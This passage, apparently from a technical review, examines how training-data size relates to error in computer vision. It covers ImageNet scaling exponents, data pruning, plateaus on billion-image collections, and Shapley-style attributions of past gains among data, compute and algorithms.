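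The Google team also found that the number of images in a collection does not fully determine its value for training. Networks trained on the 3-billion-image collection did about 1% better on ImageNet than networks of the same size trained on its 300-million-image predecessor. The advantage appeared before the networks had gone through 300 million images, when neither group had seen any image twice, so the number of distinct images cannot explain it. The newer collection must have had better labels or a more useful mix of pictures.

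The largest network reached 90.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time. On a version of the test with corrected labels, it beat earlier vision transformers only slightly. The team took this as a sign that the ImageNet task was nearly saturated.

### Judging a formula by its forecasts

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who showed that exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 could fit one learning curve almost equally well, proposed a remedy in 2022. Researchers should choose the formula that best predicts held-out points, even if another one fits the measured points more closely. Their own candidate was

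(error − a) / (g − error)^α = b × n^(−β)

where g is again the guessing level. If α is zero, this is the usual power law with a floor. If α is positive, the curve can bend where the error is still near guessing, so measurements from that region distort the exponent less.

They compared four formulas on 72 image tasks, combining six pretrained networks, four test datasets, and 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per category. They fitted each formula to results from the lower half of the range of training sizes and used it to predict results in the upper half. The new formula was the most accurate in more than 70% of the tasks. This is a fair comparison of the formulas, but the predictions extended to only twice the largest training size fitted, so it provides little evidence about forecasts for training sizes 100 times larger.

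*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses the same set of tasks to test a more flexible formula, which joins several power laws with smooth bends. The extra bends let the formula fit more kinds of curve, but they cannot help a forecaster whose measurements all come from before a bend.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also found that larger networks of the same design had larger exponents. Hestness and colleagues had concluded that better designs lower the error curve without making it steeper. If the later result holds generally, a rate measured with a small network underestimates how quickly a large one improves with more data. However, the studies measured different things. Hestness and colleagues trained networks directly on ImageNet, while Alabdulmohsin and colleagues pretrained them on a Google collection.

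Published exponents for ImageNet now vary widely. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) reports a data exponent of about 0.65 for vision transformers pretrained on 3 billion images. Wang and colleagues fitted separate curves for networks trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. They tested the networks "zero-shot", which means the networks matched images to category names without labelled examples.

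| Source | ImageNet error measure | Exponent | Error above the floor left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Top-1, trained on ImageNet | 0.309 | 49% |
| Hestness and colleagues | Top-5, trained on ImageNet | 0.488 | 33% |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Ten labelled images per category | 0.24 to 0.40 | 58% to 40% |
| *Getting ViT in Shape* | Ten labelled images per category | about 0.65 | 22% |
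| Wang and colleagues | Zero-shot, three collections | 0.36, 0.64, 0.52 | 44%, 23%, 30% |

This variation comes partly from differences in the error measure and the estimated floor. The studies also measure the amount of data differently, with some varying the number of distinct images and others the number of images processed, including repeats.

### Choosing images instead of adding them

A power law with a small exponent implies that most images in a large collection add little. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether discarding those images could make error fall faster with dataset size than the power law predicts.

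Sorscher and colleagues began with a simple theoretical case, in which one perceptron learns from examples that another perceptron has labelled. When the examples are chosen at random, the error is inversely proportional to their number. They then ranked the examples by difficulty, counting those near the boundary between the two categories as hardest, and kept only some for training. Keeping the hard examples worked better when there were many to choose from, but when there were few, it was better to keep the easy ones, because a learner that lacks the basics gains little from unusual cases.

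Keeping a fixed share of the pool, such as the hardest half, eventually gave the old exponent again. Shrinking the share as the pool grew made the error fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, so each added example removed a roughly constant fraction of the remaining error. This required an accurate ranking of the examples. With an imperfect ranking, the error fell exponentially at first and then followed a power law again.

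In Sorscher and colleagues' experiments with residual networks on CIFAR-10, house-number photographs and ImageNet, error also fell faster than a power law over the sizes they tested. On ImageNet, however, even the best rankings let them discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. With the exponent of 0.309, discarding 20% at random would raise the error by a relative 7% or so, for example from 24% to 25.7%. Most of the ten ranking methods they compared worked poorly on ImageNet, perhaps because its creators had already removed many uninformative pictures.

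A network that already had good features needed even less of the data. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet needed only a well-chosen 10% of CIFAR-10 to match its accuracy with the full dataset.

These results show that the exponent depends on how images are chosen as well as on the task. They have much less effect on a forecast based on collection size, because pruning requires a large collection to start with and mainly saves training time.

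### Where gains slow after a few thousand images

Image reconstruction means recovering a clean picture from a noisy or incomplete measurement. Klug and Heckel trained networks to remove artificial noise from photographs, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 ImageNet pictures and larger networks for the larger sets. They measured quality in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 decibels means one tenth the squared error.

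Quality rose as a power of the number of training images, with an exponent of 0.0048 up to about 6,000 images and 0.0019 beyond. These exponents are much smaller than 0.309, partly because they describe quality on a logarithmic scale. At a typical quality of 32 decibels, a tenfold increase in images adds about 0.36 decibels in the first range and 0.14 in the second, which reduces squared error by about 8% and 3% respectively. The gains are still tiny compared with those in classification.

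A forecaster who stopped measuring at 6,000 images would have been too optimistic. Extending the first slope to 6 million images gives a predicted gain of about 1.1 decibels, compared with only 0.4 for the second slope.

Klug and Heckel tested whether the slowdown came from something other than the task. Making the standard convolutional network larger did not help once the curve had flattened. In case ImageNet lacked variety, they added photographs from other collections, which gave 32.24 decibels, compared with 32.25 for the same number of photographs from ImageNet alone. A transformer network produced better images at every dataset size, but its improvement slowed in the same way. By extrapolation, the convolutional network would have needed about 150 million images to match it.

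The slowdown probably occurs because noise permanently destroys some details. For a simple linear method, Klug and Heckel proved that the error is at most a term inversely proportional to the number of training examples, plus a floor set by the noise. Once that term is small, more examples cannot help much. They found similar slowdowns when sharpening low-resolution images and when reconstructing medical scans from incomplete measurements, where the curve flattened after about 2,500 training images. Classification of clear photographs can keep improving for longer because the picture usually contains enough information to identify the object.

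### Which tasks still gain from billions of images

By 2025, scores on standard tests of common objects and captions had largely levelled off, while scores on tasks that depend on rare things, unfamiliar places or written text were still improving. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who used equal training budgets to separate the effect of more images from that of more training. Sun and colleagues had varied the two together in 2017.

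| Task | Error with 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the caption for a photograph (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Small photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100), zero-shot | 23.5% | 19.8% | 21.4% |
| Bird species, ten examples each | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Landmarks around the world, zero-shot | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Country where someone photographed an object | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |

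Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 and 100 billion pairs across the established tests as a group. They did find a significant improvement across tests of cultural diversity, which cover household items, landmarks and locations from many countries. Some individual tests departed from their group's result. Results on bird species recognition, an established test, kept improving at a steady rate, while landmark recognition improved much less after the second tenfold increase than after the first.

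Rarity in the data probably explains more than the type of test does. English accounts for about 35% of the web pages in the collection, and Maori for about 0.001%. At those rates, the 1-billion-pair subset would contain about 350 million English pairs but only about 10,000 Maori pairs, and the full collection would contain about 1 million Maori pairs. Performance on English material can therefore level off while performance on Maori is still improving quickly with more data. Wang and colleagues did find larger gains for languages with little text on the web.

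Selecting data can reduce these gains. Keeping only the 5 billion English pairs that another network rated as the best matches raised scores on the established tests but lowered them on the tests of cultural diversity. Any ranking used to remove "uninformative" images depends on an assumed set of tasks for which they are uninformative.

Other recent studies train networks on images alone, using self-supervised learning. The training exercises are made from the images themselves, such as producing matching outputs for two crops from the same picture. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained networks with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion web images without captions. They then connected each network to a language model and scored it on 16 sets of questions about pictures.

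Fan and colleagues trained the largest network on between 1 and 8 billion images, counting repeats. Its scores on questions that depend mainly on visual detail rose sharply up to 2 billion images and then levelled off. Scores on questions that require outside knowledge also levelled off at 2 billion, and scores on general questions levelled off at 4 billion. Only scores on questions about printed text and charts kept improving up to 8 billion. The collection contained only 2 billion distinct images, so the plateaus may partly reflect repetition. Fan and colleagues did not test a larger collection.

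They also found that larger networks scored better after training on web images but not after training on ImageNet alone. A study that used only ImageNet would have shown little reason to build larger networks.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-supervised network with 7 billion parameters and compares it with earlier ones. ImageNet accuracy has plateaued for networks trained with labels, with captions and with neither. The new network improved more on tasks that require information about each part of an image. A detector built on its frozen features scored 66.1% AP on COCO.

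This progress in detection cannot be attributed to data alone, because the images, the network and the training method all changed. Long training runs with large networks even made the features for individual patches of an image worse, until Siméoni and colleagues added a training step to stop the decline.

They had also chosen their images carefully, mixing a large selection from the web with ImageNet itself. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticises this approach for using test collections to find similar training images, and for repeating some of those collections' own training images up to 100 times. It warns that the resulting networks may perform poorly on other kinds of pictures. The paper describes a more lightly filtered collection of 2 billion web images, where the filtering mainly reduces the share of product photographs and pages of text. Training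 images chosen to resemble the test can be worth far more than the same number chosen at random.

### When 750,000 images beat 51 million

In an October 2026 study, *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Alvard Barseghyan and colleagues found that even randomly chosen smaller sets can do better than larger ones. They trained self-supervised networks on seven collections, varying the number of distinct images while keeping the total number of images processed the same.

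The largest effect came from satellite images. Training on a random 750,000 images, each repeated about 270 times, gave an average accuracy of 92.2% on six land-classification tasks. Training on the full collection of 51 million, each repeated about four times, gave 89.1%. The smaller set also did better with smaller and larger networks and with a second training method. But its advantage shrank from 3.1 points to 0.8 when the team scored the features with a different simple classifier.

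Satellite collections contain many near-copies of the same places, which helps explain why extra pictures add little, but why they do harm is harder to explain. The team used the same training settings for all subset sizes and ran each experiment once. Zhu and colleagues had seen face detectors get worse with more data until they adjusted a setting for each dataset size, and something similar might be happening here.

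On ImageNet, more data improved accuracy once training was long enough. A network trained on half of ImageNet was 0.9 points ahead of one trained on all of it after 20 million processed images, but 4.7 points behind after 100 million. On a collection of 15 million Flickr photographs, any subset with at least a quarter of the pictures gave nearly the same accuracy after long training, between 59.1% and 59.5%.

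Barseghyan and colleagues proposed a formula in which a smaller dataset can outperform a larger one. They fitted it to training runs that processed up to 50 million images and used it to predict the results of runs of up to 400 million. With nearest-neighbour scoring, it predicted better than three older formulas on both satellite collections and on video frames from head-mounted cameras. It was the least accurate of the four on ImageNet, the Flickr photographs and one of two driving collections, and its predictions of ImageNet accuracy were off by an average of 9.5 points.

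## How much of the past gains in vision the scaling laws explain

Scaling laws describe gains from more data and computing power, but vision also improved because researchers switched to better algorithms. Starting with a period when the data hardly changed helps separate the two effects.

### Seven years on the same images

The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017, and its organisers gave all entrants the same training images.

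| Contest | Winning method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Several deep networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Residual networks | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Deep networks | 3.0% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

The last two results are from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017), which describes the 2017 winner. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the same task, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

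The winning error fell by a factor of about 12.5, while the training set grew by less than 2%, from 1.26 to 1.28 million images. If error fell with data at the exponent of 0.488 that Hestness and colleagues measured for top-5 error, and more data could reduce it all the way to zero, the same reduction from data alone would have taken about 180 times as many images. Some of the 1,000 categories changed before 2012, so the first two results are only roughly comparable with the rest.

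Dataset size also cannot explain AlexNet's victory in 2012. The runner-up trained on the same images but used hand-designed features, and its error was 26.2%, 9.8 points higher than AlexNet's. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts the lead at about 11 points, but that matches the lead of a second entry by the AlexNet team, which used additional images and had an error of 15.3%.

Those additional images helped a little. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) lists a top-5 error of 18.2% for a single AlexNet and 16.6% for one that also trained on the wider ImageNet collection. Zeiler and Fergus cut the error by about as much, from 18.1% to 16.5%, by using smaller filters in the first layer and moving them across the image in finer steps. Averaging the predictions of five AlexNets trained without the additional images worked about as well, with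 an error of 16.4%.

Larger training sets contributed more to progress in object detection, which the contest added in 2013. The winning AP rose from 22.6% to 43.9% in one year, and Russakovsky and colleagues tried to work out why. The organisers had enlarged the detection training set, and retraining two existing detectors on it raised their scores by 3.7 and 3.1 points. Adding images from the classification task raised two other detectors' scores by 1.3 and 3.4 points. If the two gains can be added together, data accounts for roughly 4 to 7 of the 21 points. With the same data, one team's improved method scored 5.8 points higher than its previous one.

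Even here, the number of images would have been a poor guide to progress. The detection set grew by only 15%, so a gain of 3.7 points works out to about 60 points per tenfold increase, a rate that could not last. The 60,658 new photographs were unusually useful because people had marked every target object in them and the organisers had collected them in the same way as some of the test images. Scores in the PASCAL contest had also correlated with dataset size while its methods were changing.

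### What the growth of datasets would have predicted

Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, recorded the number of distinct training images for 55 notable vision systems. It estimated that dataset size grew by about 29% a year from 1998 to 2016, or tenfold in nine years. ImageNet, with about 1 million images, was the largest dataset in that period, and about a third of the systems had trained on either ImageNet or MNIST. A few much larger datasets appeared from around 2016, the largest with 3 billion images.

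This growth was slow by present standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the training datasets of current AI systems grow by an average of 2.5 times a year, so they grow tenfold in about two and a half years. That figure covers text as well as images.

Suppose a forecaster in 2010 had known both Epoch's growth rate and the top-5 exponent of 0.488. They would have predicted that seven years of 29% annual growth would multiply the data by about 5.9 and reduce the winning error from 28.2% to about 12%. The error actually fell to 2.3% by 2017, and growth in the data was not the cause, because the contest's training set had not grown as the forecast assumed.

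### Dividing a gain between causes that interact

When a contest keeps the dataset fixed, more data can't explain any of the gains. Over longer periods, data, compute and methods all changed, and the benefit of each depended on the others.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides such a gain by averaging over every order in which the changes could have happened. In Sun and colleagues' detection results, for example, going from ResNet-50 with ImageNet to ResNet-152 with JFT-300M raised the score by 6.1 points. If the network changes first, it gets 3.1 points and the data get 3.0. If the data change first, the network gets 4.2 points and the data get 1.9. The averages are about 3.65 points for the network and 2.45 for the data. The extra 1.1 points required both changes, and the method splits them equally as a reasonable convention, not because anyone measured an equal split.

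Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to ImageNet classification. They collected the top-1 accuracy, publication year, training compute and dataset size of 124 published models. Most papers did not report their compute, so the researchers estimated it, usually from the network's design and the number of images it had processed. They then fitted this formula:

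accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Compute and the number of images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The two logistic terms are then 0.71 and 0.86, and multiplying them gives a predicted accuracy of 61%, close to what AlexNet achieved.

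The fitted formula multiplies the two terms, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. It implies that AlexNet was limited more by compute than by data. With AlexNet's compute and 2012 methods, unlimited images could raise accuracy only to 71%, while unlimited compute with AlexNet's images could raise it to 86%.

When both terms are near 1, the formula is approximately a sum of two power laws, one in compute and one in data, as in the joint scaling laws. The data exponent is 0.063, so a tenfold increase in images reduces the error due to limited data to 86% of its previous value. With the exponent of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues found for top-1 error, the same increase would reduce it to 49%. One reason for the difference is that Erdil and Besiroglu's exponent describes the effect of adding data at fixed compute, while Hestness and colleagues used larger networks for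 larger training sets.

Erdil and Besiroglu took two networks and changed the year, compute and data, one at a time, from the first network's values to the second's. They did this in all six possible orders and averaged the predicted gain from each change.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
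| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 were all trained on the contest's training set. BiT-L is a large residual network that Google pretrained on JFT-300M, and ViT-e is a later vision transformer trained on an even larger collection. Data accounts for a larger share of the gain when the comparison starts from a later network, because much of the improvement in methods had already happened by then. The largest share in the 11 comparisons is 28.1%.

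Erdil and Besiroglu also list the size of each gain. Their figure of 23.7 points for AlexNet to ResNet-50 seems wrong, since their other entries imply about 14. The shares come from the fitted formula, so an error here may not affect them.

### How firm the shares are

Erdil and Besiroglu had only 124 networks, which made the effect of dataset size hard to determine. Very different sets of coefficients fitted the results about equally well. When they refitted the formula to random resamples of the networks, the data coefficients took unrealistic values about 5% of the time. To prevent this, they added priors, which are assumptions made before fitting about the likely size of each coefficient. They centred the priors on zero and chose the width by testing how well the formula predicted networks left out of the fit.

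A prior centred on zero pulls a coefficient toward zero when the evidence for it is weak, so it may have reduced the share credited to data. Even with the prior, the estimated range for the data coefficient is 0.038 to 0.089. The results for algorithms are also uncertain. The best estimate is that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, but the range is four to 25 months. Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points made little difference. Data's share stayed at 12.1% for the gains from AlexNet to BiT-L and rose from 14.8% to 17.2% for those from AlexNet to ViT-e.

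A larger problem is that the formula includes nothing about a network's design. "Algorithms" here means any improvement over the years that compute and the number of images don't explain, so cleaner labels or a better choice of photographs would also count as better algorithms.

The share of progress credited to compute also includes some of the benefit of data, because a network must process extra images to learn from them. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) trained the same 152-layer design on three collections, then adapted each network to the contest's 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy was 81.3% with the contest's own 1.28 million images, 85.4% with 14.2 million from the full ImageNet, and 87.5% with JFT-300M. The JFT-300M network, BiT-L, went through its collection 40 times, so it processed about 12 billion images, counting repeats. That is roughly 100 times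 as many as the network trained on the contest's images processed.

The 6.2-point gain from the first of these results to the last is about a quarter of the total gain from AlexNet to BiT-L. Erdil and Besiroglu's 12.1% corresponds to about 2.9 points. The 6.2 points include the effect of the extra training that made the additional images useful, while Erdil and Besiroglu attribute that effect to compute. By either estimate, most of the total gain did not depend on having more images than the contest provided.

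A more recent study of language models also suggests that gains from algorithms are hard to separate from gains from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it estimated for 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with compute. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text for a given amount of compute, which in practice meant training smaller models on more text. An attribution study would normally credit the second change to algorithms, though it consists largely of using more data. The study leaves a 6.5-fold improvement in efficiency unexplained and lists data selection as one possible cause. Nobody has shown that the same percentages hold for vision.

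### A 1989 network with later methods and more digits

Published networks differ in many ways at once, but a researcher can rebuild an old one and change it step by step. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network that LeCun and colleagues described in 1989. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters and learned from 7,291 digits. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the original 16 × 16 pixels. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the original paper.

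He then added methods that later researchers had developed. A new training objective and a new way of adjusting the weights reduced the mistakes to 72. Shifting the training digits by up to one pixel reduced them to 43. Switching off random parts of the network during training and using a simpler response function for its units reduced them to 32. He also tried the old and new methods with about seven times as many training digits.

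| Mistakes on 2,007 digits | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Later methods | 32 | 24 |

By Shapley values, the later methods account for 40 of the 58 mistakes removed (69%) and the extra digits for 18 (31%). The gains from better methods and more data partly overlapped, since adding digits removed 28 mistakes with the old methods but only eight with the new ones. The reduction of eight could be partly chance.

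Methods and data are hard to separate in this case too. The largest single improvement came from shifted digits, a form of artificial extra data, and Karpathy trained the improved versions for more passes. He also kept the network the same size, and he expected further progress to require a larger network and more computing power. His experiment therefore covers only the progress since 1989 that can be achieved with a network of the original size.

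### Applying the ImageNet exponent to JFT-300M

If the ImageNet scaling law held for any additional photographs, it should predict the gain from the largest increase in data before 2018. JFT-300M has about 250 times as many images as the contest's training set. With an exponent of 0.309 and no floor, the law predicts that this increase multiplies top-1 error by 250^(−0.309), or about 0.18. The ResNet-101 that Sun and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone had an error of 22.5%, so pretraining on JFT-300M should have reduced it to about 4%. The measured error was 20.8%.

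Much of this gap probably arises because JFT-300M's images were less useful than additional ImageNet images would have been. Hestness and colleagues had measured the effect of adding ImageNet images from the same 1,000 categories, with carefully checked labels. JFT-300M had different categories and many wrong labels, and in pretraining for detection it took more than 25 JFT images to match one ImageNet image. If the same ratio applied to classification, the 300 million JFT images would be equivalent to at most 12 million ImageNet images, and the predicted error would be about 11%.

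Wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained for 90 passes on both the contest's images and the full ImageNet, which has 11 times as many hand-checked images. The exponent predicts that error would fall from 18.7% to about 9%, but it fell only to 14.6%. Most of the added photographs showed things outside the contest's 1,000 categories.

Sun and colleagues also did not enlarge their network to suit the data. On the trend that Hestness and colleagues measured, the best network for 250 times the data would have about 24 times as many parameters, or roughly 1 billion compared with ResNet-101's 45 million or so. Sun and colleagues also stopped training after four of the ten scheduled passes.

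BiT-L tests the last two explanations, capacity and training time, because it had 928 million parameters and made 40 passes over JFT-300M. Its error was a third lower than when the same network was trained on the contest's images, whereas Sun and colleagues' error had fallen by only 8%. Capacity and training time therefore mattered a great deal. But BiT-L's error was still 12.5%, and the exponent predicts about 3.5%.

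An error floor would account for some of the remaining difference, since some photographs show several objects but have only one label. This affects top-5 error less. In the BiT comparison, top-5 error fell by 65%, from 4.35% to 1.54%, but the law for top-5 error predicts a fall to about 0.3%.

### Would deep networks have won without a million images?

Starting the comparison at AlexNet leaves out the earlier growth in datasets. Object-recognition researchers had already gone from about 3,000 training photographs in Caltech 101 to 1.28 million in ImageNet, about 400 times as many. If deep networks could not have beaten older methods without that increase, then attributing none of the gains between AlexNet and ResNet-50 to data gives a misleading picture of how vision improved.

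Zeiler and Fergus's experiments support this objection. They trained a network much like AlexNet from scratch on Caltech 101, with 30 photographs per category, and it reached 46.5% accuracy. Two systems with hand-designed or separately learned features had reached 81.4% and 84.3%. When Zeiler and Fergus pretrained the network on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on Caltech 101, it reached 86.5%. On Caltech 256, a larger collection, the pretrained network needed only six photographs per category to beat the best earlier result, which used 60.

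The comparison is a little unfair to deep networks, because Zeiler and Fergus used a network designed for over a million training images. Someone aiming for the best result on Caltech 101 would have chosen a smaller one. But the gap was nearly 38 points, so a researcher who ran this test in 2008 would have had good reason to prefer hand-designed features.

Training AlexNet on subsets of ImageNet gives a better idea of how many images it needed. *Variational Autoencoder for Deep Learning of Images, Labels and Captions* (2016) reports AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 19.8% with a tenth of the labelled training set, 38.6% with a fifth, 50.3% with three-fifths and 57.1% with all of it. The runner-up in 2012 had a top-5 error of 26.2%, which probably corresponds to a top-1 accuracy of 50 to 55%. By this rough estimate, AlexNet would have needed 60 to 90% of the training set to match the runner-up trained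 on all of it. The runner-up would also have done worse with fewer images, so AlexNet might still have won if both had trained on a smaller set, though probably not on one of only 128,000 images.

Not every task or later method needed a million images. With the same tenth of ImageNet, the newer GoogLeNet reached 32.2%, well above AlexNet. By 2015 programs had reached 95% on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 small training pictures. That is a twenty-fifth of the contest's total, but it is 5,000 pictures for each of ten categories, compared with about 1,280 per category in the contest and 30 in Caltech 101. AlexNet needed enough data for its own design and task, and better designs later reduced that requirement.

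Data can be necessary for a gain without accounting for all of it. More data made AlexNet's victory in the 2012 contest possible, but the runner-up had the same images and benefited from them far less, so the difference between the two entries came from the method.

Shapley values do not help when one change is harmful without the other. On Caltech 101, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, from 84.3% with the best earlier system to 86.5% with the pretrained network. Suppose that ImageNet photographs would have been useless to the earlier system. If the deep network replaces that system first, accuracy falls by 37.8 points, and adding ImageNet then raises it by 40. If ImageNet is added first, accuracy stays the same, and switching to the network then raises it by 2.2 points. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, credits data with 20 points and the deep network with −17.8. These credits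 sum to the actual gain, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that deep networks held vision back.
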